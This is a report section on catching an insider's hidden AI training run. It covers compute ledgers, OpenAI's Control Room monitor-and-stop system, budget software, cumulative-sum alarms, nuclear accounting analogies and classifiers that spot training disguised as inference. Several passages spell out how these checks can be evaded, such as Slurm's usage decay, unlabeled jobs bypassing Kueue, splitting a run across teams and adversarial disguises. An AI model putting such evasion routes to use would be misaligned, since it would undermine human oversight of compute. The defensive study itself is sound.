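The total for a training run will be too low if some of its jobs were never recorded. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes checking whether the computing that auditors can examine matches the company's description from checking whether there is any other computing that they can't examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for treaties between countries, and uses the term "compute accounting" for making sure that a known data centre has no large undeclared uses.

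Inside a company, the accounting starts with a known total. The example cluster has 100,000 chips, so each day's entries, including idle time, must add up to 2,400,000 GPU-hours. If an insider deleted the entry for one of the daily jobs, the ledger would be 48,000 GPU-hours short.

Recording the job as idle time would make the total add up again. Dean and Larsen's example of a public report lists 7% of the company's computing as idle. On this cluster that would be 168,000 GPU-hours a day, more than three times the amount needed to hide the run. Somebody therefore has to check that the chips recorded as idle are not in use.

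A chip that is training a model draws much more power than an idle one. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then comparing the estimate with what its owner declared. They warn that doing this between countries that don't trust each other still poses unsolved technical problems. They also aim to detect larger runs, which use thousands of chips for several months, while the example run uses 2,000 for three weeks. A company has an easier job because it can read activity counters on its own chips. It should give the task to people who can't edit the ledger.

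### Control Room

OpenAI already runs a central register for part of its computing. Its November 2026 post *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research inference job, meaning any in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, tests and data processing.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (Song, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Ifeng, explains how Control Room stops a job. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and when they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

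The whole process takes at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions instead of checking Control Room every time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. One of the jobs in the example would use about 19 GPU-hours in 35 seconds, so the delay doesn't matter for catching split runs.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service is back. An insider therefore can't escape the system by disabling it. A company could apply the same principle to its lineage record, so that the scheduler won't start large jobs while the record is unavailable. This would be expensive, because a one-hour failure could leave many of the 100,000 chips idle, but without this rule an insider would have a reason to make the record fail.

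Control Room has limits as a defence against splitting. OpenAI's description covers jobs in which a model produces output. Pre-training processes existing text and doesn't need to request output from a model, so a pre-training run like the example might never trigger a permission request. According to Song, the automatic refusal covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Until that is finished, the refusal might not cover a secret model that nobody has classified as frontier. Models that serve customers run on a separate system with its own emergency controls.

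OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that Control Room adds up the compute used to train a model or records which checkpoint a job started from. It stops jobs by their ID, and a split run has a new ID every day. If someone stopped the example's tenth job, the insider would lose only the work since the last checkpoint and could continue from there in an eleventh. To stop the whole run, the company would have to block every job that tries to load one of the run's checkpoints.

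## Compute budgets for projects and teams

A compute budget caps the total GPU-hours that a project or team may use in a period. Every job draws on the same budget, so splitting the work into smaller jobs doesn't get around the cap. If the invented run drew on the budget of a project with 500,000 GPU-hours left, its first ten daily jobs would use 480,000, leaving too little for the eleventh.

With a budget, the company also doesn't have to work out which jobs belong together. But a budget treats all of a project's work alike, so it limits the size of a hidden run without revealing that one exists.

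Most of the evidence on compute budgets comes from universities and government supercomputing centres, which use them to ration scarce machines. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) found that jobs under the largest 1% of allocations were about as long as those of users in general, averaging 3.3 hours against 3.4.

### How cluster software keeps the accounts

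Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, can enforce both kinds of limit. According to *Resource Limits* by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, one setting caps the GPU-minutes of a single job. Another, GrpTRESMins, caps the total for all past, present and future jobs in an account and any accounts beneath it. A company could give a department one budget and each of its teams a smaller one, and Slurm would apply both.

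When an account reaches the cap, Slurm kills its running jobs and starts no new ones. In the example, it would kill the eleventh job ten hours in. An optional "safe" mode starts a job only if the remaining budget covers all of it, so the eleventh job would not start. Safe mode also lets a running job finish even if someone lowers the limit, so an administrator who wants to stop a suspicious job has to cancel it directly.

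The cap doesn't work as a fixed budget under Slurm's default settings. Slurm takes the account's usage from the total it uses to set queue priority, and the weight of past usage in that total halves every seven days (SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*). After 21 days the example run would count as about 424,000 GPU-hours. It could continue forever without passing about 485,000, so a budget of 500,000 would never stop it. *Announcing slurm-quota* (Palancher, 2026) presented a separate quota tool. When another administrator objected that Slurm already had a cap, Palancher pointed to this decay. But the new tool can't check the quota again when Slurm restarts a failed job.

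Administrators can instead turn off the decay and have the total reset to zero at a fixed interval, but users can then split a run across two periods. A monthly budget of 528,000 GPU-hours would cover eleven of the example's jobs at the end of one month and the other ten at the start of the next.

Companies that use Kubernetes, as OpenAI does, can manage their queues with Kueue, an open-source add-on. Kueue's quotas limit how many chips a team holds at one time, not how many GPU-hours it uses in total. A team with a quota of 2,000 GPUs could run them all for 21 days and use 1,008,000 GPU-hours without exceeding its quota. Kueue also lets a company add its own checks before a job starts, and one of these could compare the team's total use with a budget.

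Budget software can count only the jobs that pass through it. On clusters from Verda, a cloud provider, jobs without a queue label bypass Kueue, the software that enforces quotas. A company that relies on budgets should have the cluster reject unlabeled jobs.

### Hard caps, soft caps and priority

| Type of budget | What happens at the limit | The example run on a budget of 500,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
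| Hard cap | No more jobs start | Stops after 10 jobs |
| Soft cap with a 25% margin | Jobs continue normally through the margin, then go to the back of the queue | 13 jobs run normally and the other 8 wait for spare chips |
| Share of priority | There is no limit, but heavy users wait longer | All 21 jobs run, perhaps late |

The soft cap in the table follows ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*. During the first 11 months of the year, ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lets projects on its two main programmes run very large jobs normally until they reach 125% of their allocation. After that, the jobs get low priority. Jefferson Lab's *Allocations & fair share* describes a looser version, in which a project that has used up its time can run almost nothing while any project with time left has jobs waiting.

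A share of priority, usually called fair share, only determines whose jobs run first. SchedMD states that it doesn't cut off anyone's access, and Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* works similarly.

Soft caps make sense for a centre that wants to keep an expensive machine busy, but they are nearly useless for enforcing an approval rule, because a patient insider can wait for spare chips and use them without approval. A company can get the benefit of a hard cap without leaving chips idle by requiring a signature whenever a team exceeds its budget.

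### What a budget guarantees

Suppose that every budget is a hard cap and every job counts towards one. The most that someone can gather unseen is then the sum of the unspent hours, or slack, in the projects they can reach:

M = (b₁ − u₁) + (b₂ − u₂) + … 

Here b is a project's budget and u is the compute it has used or will need for its own work. If 42 projects each have 24,000 GPU-hours of slack, M is 1,008,000, exactly enough for the example run. No single project's slack could cover a 48,000 GPU-hour job, but each could cover half a day on 2,000 chips, so the run would still take 21 days.

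| Rule | Most that can gather unseen | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 42 projects within reach, 24,000 GPU-hours of slack each | 1,008,000 | 100% |
| Slack cut to 10,000 per project | 420,000 | 42% |
| Slack arrives as 6,000 a quarter and then expires | 252,000 a quarter | 25% a quarter |
| No transfers, and the splitter can charge only three projects | 72,000 | 7% |
| All three changes together | 7,500 a quarter | 0.7% a quarter |

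The University of Maryland releases most yearly allocations in quarterly parts, and unused hours expire at the end of each quarter. Expiry slows a splitter down but doesn't reduce the yearly total, so someone who used each quarter's leftover hours before they expired could still finish the run in a year. Gradual release also helps keep hours available for later in the year. When a yearly budget is released all at once, nearly all of it is unspent in January, and a splitter could take hours that the project will need in autumn without anyone noticing until then.

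Many centres take back unused time instead of letting it expire. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, projects on one US Energy Department programme will lose half of their remaining time if they have used less than a quarter of their total by 1 March 2027. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* allows the centre to take back up to 75% of a project's unused balance in the worst cases. Centres commonly give the recovered hours to other projects, which reduces the total amount of unused time only if those projects use them.

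Banning compute transfers between projects stops someone who is splitting up work from collecting many projects' unused compute in one place. ACCESS, a programme that gives US researchers time on computers at many institutions, doesn't let projects move credits to one another. Kueue lets teams in the same group borrow one another's unused chips without limit unless an administrator sets one. Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* shows how to set that limit to zero. A ban does little if people can easily join other projects, so the company should log who adds whom to which project.

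### How much time goes unspent

Real slack can be much larger than in the example. NERSC, a US government supercomputing centre in California, gives figures for its Perlmutter machine in *Allocation Reductions*. On 1 October 2024, 39.7% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their original GPU award by the end of the year, and another 23.9% had already done so. The remaining projects, about 36%, were on course to fall short of 90%. The 2018 workload analysis covers an earlier group of US machines. From mid-2011 to 2016, projects together used at least 80% of the time awarded on each of the large machines, and over 90% on three of them.

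The example cluster can supply 876 million GPU-hours a year. If the company assigned all of it to budgets and projects left 10% unused, about 88 million GPU-hours would be left over, or 87 times what the hidden run needs. AI companies don't seem to publish figures for unused compute, and they may leave less unused because they are often short of chips. But even 1% would be enough for eight such runs. Trimming budgets will therefore rarely be enough on its own, and companies have to rely mainly on limiting how many projects' budgets each person can draw on.

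### Computing that budgets miss

Centres often discount or give away capacity that would otherwise sit idle. According to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, projects that have run out of time can submit "overrun" jobs at no charge, and GPU jobs submitted as interruptible are charged a quarter of the normal rate after the first two hours. If a company offered the same discount, each daily job in the example would draw 15,000 GPU-hours from its budget instead of 48,000, and the whole run would draw 315,000. A run that saves checkpoints would lose little work to interruptions.

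The company can keep the discounts if it keeps separate totals of what a project owes and the GPU-hours it actually used. The approval rule should be based only on the GPU-hours. Slurm can multiply a job's recorded usage by a discount factor, and a job with a factor of zero adds nothing to the account, so the GPU-hours should come from an undiscounted record such as Dean and Larsen's ledger.

A project leader can hide a run in a big enough budget, even without a discount. The example run would take up 5% of an annual budget of 20 million GPU-hours. The leader could also drop some planned work and use those hours for the hidden run, so that total use matched the plan exactly. Giving each approved model its own budget would make this harder, but someone would still have to check that the jobs were training that model.

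Top-ups can undo a budget if one person can approve them. When projects on ALCF's main programmes ask for hours beyond their allocation, two committees and the centre's management review the request. A company could reasonably require two signatures. It also has to add up the top-ups, because 21 separate requests for 48,000 GPU-hours would recreate the original problem. ACCESS avoids this for small and medium projects by allowing only one supplement, of up to half the credit limit for that project size.

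People can split budgets as well as jobs to stay under an approval threshold. ACCESS reviews small requests lightly, so a researcher could be tempted to open several small projects instead of one large one. ACCESS generally allows one project per research grant and tells close collaborators to submit a joint request. A company needs a similar rule about who can open a project and how much computing each project starts with.

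Finally, people can charge work to the wrong project. NERSC users who belong to several projects choose which one to charge for each job, and users whose project runs out of time can switch to another that still has some (NERSC). This is convenient for honest users, but a project's hours may go to work its leader knows nothing about. Leaders with plenty of hours left have little reason to check. A monthly list of the largest jobs and who ran them would take a few minutes to read, and statistical alarms on usage could flag months that need a closer look.

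### The cost to research

Exploratory research uses computing unevenly. A team might run small tests for two months and then need a large experiment to find out whether the idea works. Suppose the team has 600,000 GPU-hours a year, released at 50,000 a month, and the experiment needs 150,000. If unused hours carry over, the team has to save them for three months. If they expire, it needs an exception to run the experiment.

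Computing centres have found partial solutions. The University of Maryland lets groups arrange in advance for their allocations to vary by quarter. *Resource Allocation Reductions*, from the US national laboratory NLR, explains that the laboratory now compares each project's usage with the project's own plan, because a growing number of users had asked for allocations that vary by quarter. The University of Kentucky's *Constraints on Allocations* describes a "guard rail" under which unused hours carry over but a monthly ceiling prevents excessive use. The university accepts that the ceiling will sometimes stop people from using hours they have.

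Tight budgets also encourage researchers to ask for more than they need. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015), which draws on interviews with supercomputer users, describes a scientist who requested 62 million hours, received 50 million, and concluded that they should ask for 75 million next time. If everyone does that and some requests are granted in full, more teams will have spare hours. Taking back unused hours discourages inflated requests but gives teams a reason to use up their hours before the deadline, much as Colombian agencies may have hurried to spend their budgets at the end of the year. A rush of low-value jobs would also make a hidden run harder to spot.

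A shared reserve would probably work better than slack in every budget. Suppose the 24,000 GPU-hours of slack in each of the 42 projects is meant to cover unexpected needs. If those needs vary independently, high demand in some projects will partly cancel out low demand in others. A pooled reserve could then give about the same protection with 24,000 × √42, or roughly 156,000 GPU-hours, provided that projects promptly return what they don't need. Needs often rise together, for instance before a product launch, so the real reserve would have to be larger. More teams would have to ask for hours, but each withdrawal would need a signature, so someone splitting jobs couldn't use the reserve unnoticed.

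### Budgets for a whole company

In 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the US government set compute budgets for whole AI companies. Under one option, companies would use at least 70% of their computing to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split. The group drew up the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

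The plan, like a project budget, has to deal with work charged to the wrong category. For example, a company could pay an outside customer to generate training data with its models, so the proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data. The AI Futures Project also thinks auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Publication is meant to make this matter less, because a company that labeled capabilities research as safety work would be sharing the results with its competitors. The group still assumes in its projections that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would.

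Shares this broad wouldn't catch one insider, since the hidden run takes up only 2% of the example cluster.

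## Detecting slow accumulation in cluster usage statistics

A hidden run that fits inside a team's budget can still push the team's usage above its normal level. A company can check for this by comparing each team's GPU-hours with that team's past usage. Unlike a bunching test, this comparison can work even when no job is close to the approval limit. But honest teams' usage also rises and falls a lot, so the company first needs to know how much usage normally varies.

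### What normal use looks like

Most jobs on an AI cluster are tiny, and a few large ones use most of the chip time. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 GPUs. The clusters ran 4 million jobs, which used just over 150 million GPU-hours, an average of about 38 each. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of them called Kalos. *SAKURAONE* (2026) covers a Japanese cluster of about 800 GPUs that a team used to develop medical language models.

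| Cluster | Period | Small jobs | Large jobs | Jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger cluster | 11 months to 2024 | Over 90% of jobs needed less than one server and used under 10% of GPU time | Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used over 66% of GPU time | 24% |
| Kalos | March to August 2023 | Tests of models made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time | Pre-training made up 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time | About 40% across both clusters |
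| SAKURAONE | December 2024 to March 2025 | Single-server jobs made up 76.9% of jobs and 1.8% of GPU time | Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of jobs and 73.3% of GPU time | 16.9% |

A daily job in the example uses 48,000 GPU-hours, more than 1,200 times as many as the average job at Meta. If the company has a similar mix of work, the job would appear near the top of a daily list of the largest jobs. Anyone reading the list would still have to know which of the large jobs were legitimate.

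An alarm for large jobs that stop early and restart would go off constantly, because interruptions are also normal. Only 60% of jobs on Meta's larger cluster ran to completion, and higher-priority work displaced another 10%. One Meta job on 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times. Meta also capped jobs at seven days. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of GPU time, because researchers often set a generous maximum length and stop training once it no longer helps.

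Compute use also varies widely between teams. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes ten days on a university cluster with 150 users, during which the chemistry department reserved 38.2% of the GPU time and operations research reserved 0.7%. A single limit for both would either flag chemistry all the time or never flag operations research, so each team needs a limit based on its own history.

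The history has to be recent. Many researchers have relied on 2017 records from Philly, a Microsoft cluster described in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019). The average job in those records used 1.9 GPUs. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) cautioned that they might not reflect modern clusters. In 2023 the average job at the Shanghai laboratory used 6.3 GPUs.

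### Why a single-day alarm fails

Suppose one of the company's larger teams uses an average of 100,000 GPU-hours a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely daily usage varies) of 48,000. If daily usage follows a bell curve, it is within one standard deviation of the average, between 52,000 and 148,000 GPU-hours, on about two days in three. An insider who charges the example run to this team adds 48,000 GPU-hours, exactly one standard deviation, to its usage every day.

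A common rule is to raise an alarm when a figure is more than three standard deviations from the average. For this team, the upper limit would be 244,000 GPU-hours a day. The hidden run raises average daily use to 148,000, and the chance of passing the limit on a given day is about 2.3%. JMP, a maker of statistics software, puts the average wait for an alarm at about 44 days. The run takes 21 days, and the chance of catching it in that time is about 38%.

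With the limit at two standard deviations, the average wait would drop to about six days. But if the company monitored 200 teams this way, it would get four or five false alarms every day.

The run is hard to see only because this team's usage varies so much. In a small team with a standard deviation of 5,000, the same run would add almost ten standard deviations and stand out on the first day. A company should therefore worry most about its largest and most erratic teams.

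### The cumulative sum test

A better test adds up small excesses over many days. The company keeps a running total for each team:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the team's usage on day t, m is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the running total, S, passes a threshold, h. On a normal day S tends to fall by k. It can't go below zero, so low usage in a quiet month can't mask a later run of high usage.

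Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that setting k to half the rise the company wants to catch gives the fastest average detection of that rise for a given rate of false alarms. For a rise of 48,000 GPU-hours a day, k is 24,000. A common choice for h is five standard deviations, or 240,000. During the hidden run, the total grows by an average of 48,000 − 24,000 = 24,000 a day, so it should reach h in about ten days.

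In this invented record, the run starts on day 4:

| Day | Team's usage (x) | x − m − k | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | −44,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 150,000 | +26,000 | 26,000 |
| 3 | 90,000 | −34,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 165,000 | +41,000 | 41,000 |
| 5 | 130,000 | +6,000 | 47,000 |
| 6 | 210,000 | +86,000 | 133,000 |
| 7 | 110,000 | −14,000 | 119,000 |
| 8 | 185,000 | +61,000 | 180,000 |
| 9 | 155,000 | +31,000 | 211,000 |
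| 10 | 175,000 | +51,000 | 262,000 (alarm) |

No single day reaches 244,000, but the running total passes its threshold on the seventh day of the run. That is a little faster than average because the team's own work was also heavy that week.

Tables published by SAS, another statistics software company, give an average of 10.4 days to detection for these settings. By then the insider has used about 498,000 GPU-hours, half of what the run needs. The tables show an average of one false alarm per team every 931 days. Other sources, such as the online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, give 465 days because they use a two-sided test, which also raises an alarm when usage falls. A company might want the two-sided test anyway, since an unexplained fall could mean that jobs are missing from the records.

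With one false alarm per team every 931 days, the one-sided test would give a company with 200 teams a false alarm every 4.7 days, or about 78 a year. The two-sided test would give one every 2.3 days. Even if somebody attempted a hidden run every year, nearly 99% of the one-sided test's alarms would be false.

The company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold:

| Threshold (h) | False alarms among 200 teams | Average time to detection | Share of the run completed |
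|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | One every 1.7 days | 8.4 days | 40% |
| 5 standard deviations | One every 4.7 days | 10.4 days | 49% |
| 6 standard deviations | One every 12.8 days | 12.4 days | 59% |

Raising the alarm threshold from five to six standard deviations looks worthwhile because it removes almost two thirds of the false alarms and gives the insider only two more days before detection.

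The company can also start the total halfway to the threshold, for instance when it resets the test after an alarm. The statistics software maker SigmaXL calculates that this cuts the average detection time from 10.4 days to 6.4 if usage is already too high when the test starts. False alarms become about 8% more frequent.

### Runs spread over several teams

The test weakens quickly if an insider can charge jobs to more than one team. Suppose the insider splits the run evenly between two teams, each as variable as the first. Usage then rises by only half a standard deviation in each team, and the average time for each team's test to raise an alarm increases to 38 days. The first alarm from either team would come after about three weeks on average, when the run is finishing. With four teams, each test would take 142 days on average, and the first alarm would usually come well after the run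 had ended.

The company could instead add two teams' usage together and test the sum. If those were the two teams splitting the run, the run would amount to 0.7 standard deviations of their combined usage and take about 19 days to detect. But 200 teams make 19,900 pairs, and testing every pair would produce about 21 false alarms a day. The company would need some other reason to suspect a particular pair, such as a user who belongs to both teams.

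Testing the whole cluster's usage works even less well. If 16 teams' usage varies independently, each with a standard deviation of 48,000, their combined usage has a standard deviation of 48,000 × √16 = 192,000. The hidden run's usage is a quarter of that, so detection would again take 142 days on average.

On a busy cluster, even this is too optimistic. Kokolis and colleagues describe Meta's two clusters as fully loaded at 83% and 85% of capacity. When chips are scarce, a hidden run takes them from other jobs, so other users wait longer but the cluster's total usage barely changes.

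### Honest changes in usage

The detection times above come from theory rather than trials on real clusters. They assume that a team's average usage stays constant and that each day's usage is independent of the next day's, but neither assumption holds in AI research.

*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses 2021 records from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where jobs longer than a day accounted for 70% of GPU-hours. Usage rose when one of these jobs started and stayed higher until it ended. Heavy days therefore tend to come in a row, and the running total can reach the threshold much more often than the tables suggest. The cluster also emptied for about a day every two to five weeks, apparently for maintenance, so a company should leave such days out of its averages.

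A team's usage also changes as its project moves through phases. On SAKURAONE, jobs on 17 to 32 servers were common from mid-January to early March 2025, while the team trained its models on large amounts of text. From mid-February, the team ran more medium-sized jobs, probably because it had started adapting the models to specific tasks. When a team starts an approved run on 2,000 chips, its usage rises exactly as it would during the hidden run.

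Recalculating each team's average every week would stop some of these false alarms, but it would also gradually absorb a hidden run into normal usage. It is safer to change the average only after someone has found out why usage rose.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel handle it as liquids and powders, so nobody can count it piece by piece. A thief could take a large amount at once or a little at a time. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, argues that security clearances and rules requiring people to work in pairs aren't enough to stop insiders, who might be acting under threats to their families, for example. Kikuchi wants plants to measure their material often, over small areas, to catch slow theft.

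The basic calculation works like a bank balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The balance should be zero when nothing is missing, but every measurement has some error. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, explains how large a loss must be for inspectors to detect it reliably. If they set the alarm at 1.65 standard deviations, 5% of balances with no loss will trigger it. To have a 95% chance of triggering it, a loss must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, or 3.3 in total.

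The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports an estimate for Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant that was then being tested. With measurement errors of 1% and one material balance a year, inspectors could reliably detect a loss there only if it reached 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the target. Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized the system, but the 1% figure came from the IAEA, which had not lowered it between 1990 and 2001.

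More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. By the same formula, and ignoring other sources of error, a weekly balance at Rokkasho could reveal a loss of about 5 kilograms. But a full stocktake takes about a week, so to do frequent balances, operators have to estimate how much plutonium is inside their equipment, a practice called near-real-time accounting.

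Statisticians then had to decide how to test a long series of small balances. One candidate was the cumulative sum test, which they call Page's test. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared it with related tests by how quickly each found a loss and how often each caught a sudden loss. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that inspectors can't have the most sensitive and the most timely detection at once.

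Burr and colleagues note that frequent testing is much better at catching a sudden theft, but a single test at the end of the year is slightly more likely to catch a thief who removes material slowly over that year. Inspectors who test every week have to set a higher alarm threshold for each test to keep the yearly rate of false alarms the same. A single yearly test can use the whole false-alarm allowance on one decision, made after all the evidence is in.

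The company faces the same choice. Over 21 days, the example team's total usage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 220,000 GPU-hours. The run adds 1,008,000 GPU-hours, or 4.6 standard deviations, so a single test at the end would almost certainly detect it, but only after the model was finished. If the insider spread the run over a year, the standard deviation of the yearly total would be about 917,000 GPU-hours, and the smallest excess the company could reliably detect would be about 3 million, three times the whole run.

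Burr and colleagues suggest using two of Page's tests together, one with a large k and a small h for sudden losses, and one with a small k and a large h for slow ones. In the SAS tables, setting k at a quarter of a standard deviation and h at eight cuts the time to detect a half-size rise from 38 days to 29. That is still too slow to catch the example run when two teams share it, but it would help detect a run that lasted several months. Running both tests also causes more false alarms.

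### What happened when plutonium went missing

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977. By April, government scientists had revised the gap to 59 kilograms, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The government blamed a calculation error and ruled out theft. Most of the difference had gone into waste or decayed into another element. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The revised gap was still more than seven times the IAEA's target.

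A separate fuel factory at the same site had about 69 kilograms unaccounted for by 1994. The explanation was that powder had stuck to the equipment, but inspectors couldn't measure it accurately enough to rule out theft. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the unaccounted amount was below 10 kilograms.

At Thorp, a British plant, a pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium into the building. The loss went unnoticed for eight months, although the operator had claimed in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. Kikuchi cites the leak as evidence that accounting works, because the plant's safeguards staff were the first to notice that the figures didn't match. Lyman cites it as a failure because they took so long. Lyman's argument is stronger if the aim is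 to stop a thief, who could have been gone for months. A company would have to notice even sooner to stop a training run that lasts three weeks.

None of these cases turned out to be theft, so they show how quickly plants notice and explain a loss, not how well they catch insiders. Finding the cause took longer than the statistics suggest, and at the fuel factory it required taking the plant apart.

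### Explaining usage before testing it

A company can measure its compute use much more accurately than a plutonium plant can measure its material, because the company's scheduler records almost exactly how many GPU-hours each job used. The uncertainty is in how much the team would have used without the hidden run. The company can reduce it by finding out what the team's jobs were for.

The most useful step is probably to subtract approved training runs before testing. If storage logs link a job to an approved model, the company leaves the job out of the team's daily figure. A project name isn't enough, because an insider could borrow one. In the published records, a few large jobs account for most GPU time, so the remaining usage should be much steadier. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 12,000 GPU-hours a day instead of 48,000. The hidden run then equals four standard deviations, and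 the SAS tables give an average detection time of two days. If the insider spreads the run evenly over four such teams, each team's usage rises by one standard deviation, and each team's test takes 10.4 days on average instead of 142.

After an alarm, an investigator can start with the team's largest unexplained jobs and ask which model each one produced. If the logs don't show this, hardware measurements may show whether a job was training. A company can pause a job and inspect its files the same day, whereas a nuclear plant might need months to settle such a question. If nobody has explained the usage within two days, the company could require approval for the team's large jobs until somebody does.

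## Recognising training that is labelled as something else

If a company counts only training towards its approval limit, it has to know which jobs are training. Someone could label the example's 21 daily jobs "evaluation", or say they serve a finished model to customers, and the training total would stay at zero. Counting every job would prevent this, but it would also include the work of serving customers, which can use a large part of a company's computing and doesn't need the kind of approval the limit is for.

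"Evaluation" is a poor cover for a training job of 48,000 GPU-hours. Evaluations normally use very little GPU time, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's records show, so one that large would look odd to anyone who read the job list. Serving is a better cover because it does use thousands of chips for days. Workload classification therefore mainly needs to distinguish training from inference (running a model without changing it, as serving does).

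### What training looks like from outside

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each weight should change, and in the update they apply those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. For a model with N weights, the forward pass takes about 2N operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) and the backward pass about 4N, so training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

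Training also needs extra memory for the calculated changes to the model's weights and related bookkeeping. When a run uses many chips, they have to combine their changes before the next step can start. Power use is high while the chips compute and drops while they exchange data, and in a large run this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference is less regular because requests arrive at unpredictable times and vary in length.

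Cluster owners already have many of the measurements they need. The scheduler keeps records, and operators commonly monitor power and network traffic to keep the machines healthy. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chips can also count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips. Ansari cited earlier classifiers that reached 95% accuracy, but noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them. Researchers published three sets of such tests over the next six months.

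### Nine counters read once a second

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down the job. Once a second, they recorded how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in and out of the chip. None of these readings reveals the code, the data or the weights.

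The dataset contained 1,404 recordings from nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training recordings were of training disguised as something else. The classifier was a random forest, which takes the most common answer from a large set of decision trees. It used 30 seconds of readings at a time and was 98.2% accurate overall. With only five seconds, accuracy was almost the same.

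The pattern over time matters more than the average level. In a separate check on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups, and 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training.

The 98.2% figure includes disguises from the classifier's training data. To test the classifier on new ones, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and then improved the classifier.

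| Disguises | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: first attempts | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Round 2: imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| Round 3: mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| Round 4: combinations on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| Round 4: training on several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Round 5: full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

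Once the classifier had trained on a particular disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The last column is a better guide to how it would perform against an insider, who might invent a disguise the company has never seen. In round 5 the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, which Rahman and Tajdari compare to a developer stealing the regulator's software. This is more plausible inside a company, where the insider may work near the people who built the classifier. The company should restrict access to the classifier, as it would to its fraud checks.

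The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. A serving job that runs all day has 2,880 half-minute periods, so at that rate 88 would look like training. The company should therefore raise an alarm only when a large share of a job's periods look like training. Even then, some harmless programs will probably look like training all day. If 3% of 50 large, honestly labelled jobs did so, investigators would have one or two to check each day, which is manageable.

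All of these tests used between one and eight chips in a single server. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much. Their results on several chips support this, but nobody has yet shown it for a run on 2,000 chips.

The readings also have to be genuine. Software on the server collects them, so someone who controls the server could send false numbers or replay old ones. An ordinary researcher who only submits jobs shouldn't have that control, but a cluster administrator might. Measurements from outside the server would help. Rahman and Tajdari put a cheap power meter on the plug of one desktop computer and found that some disguises made its main processor work unusually hard. The rest of the computer then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work, a difference the chip's own counters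 did not show.

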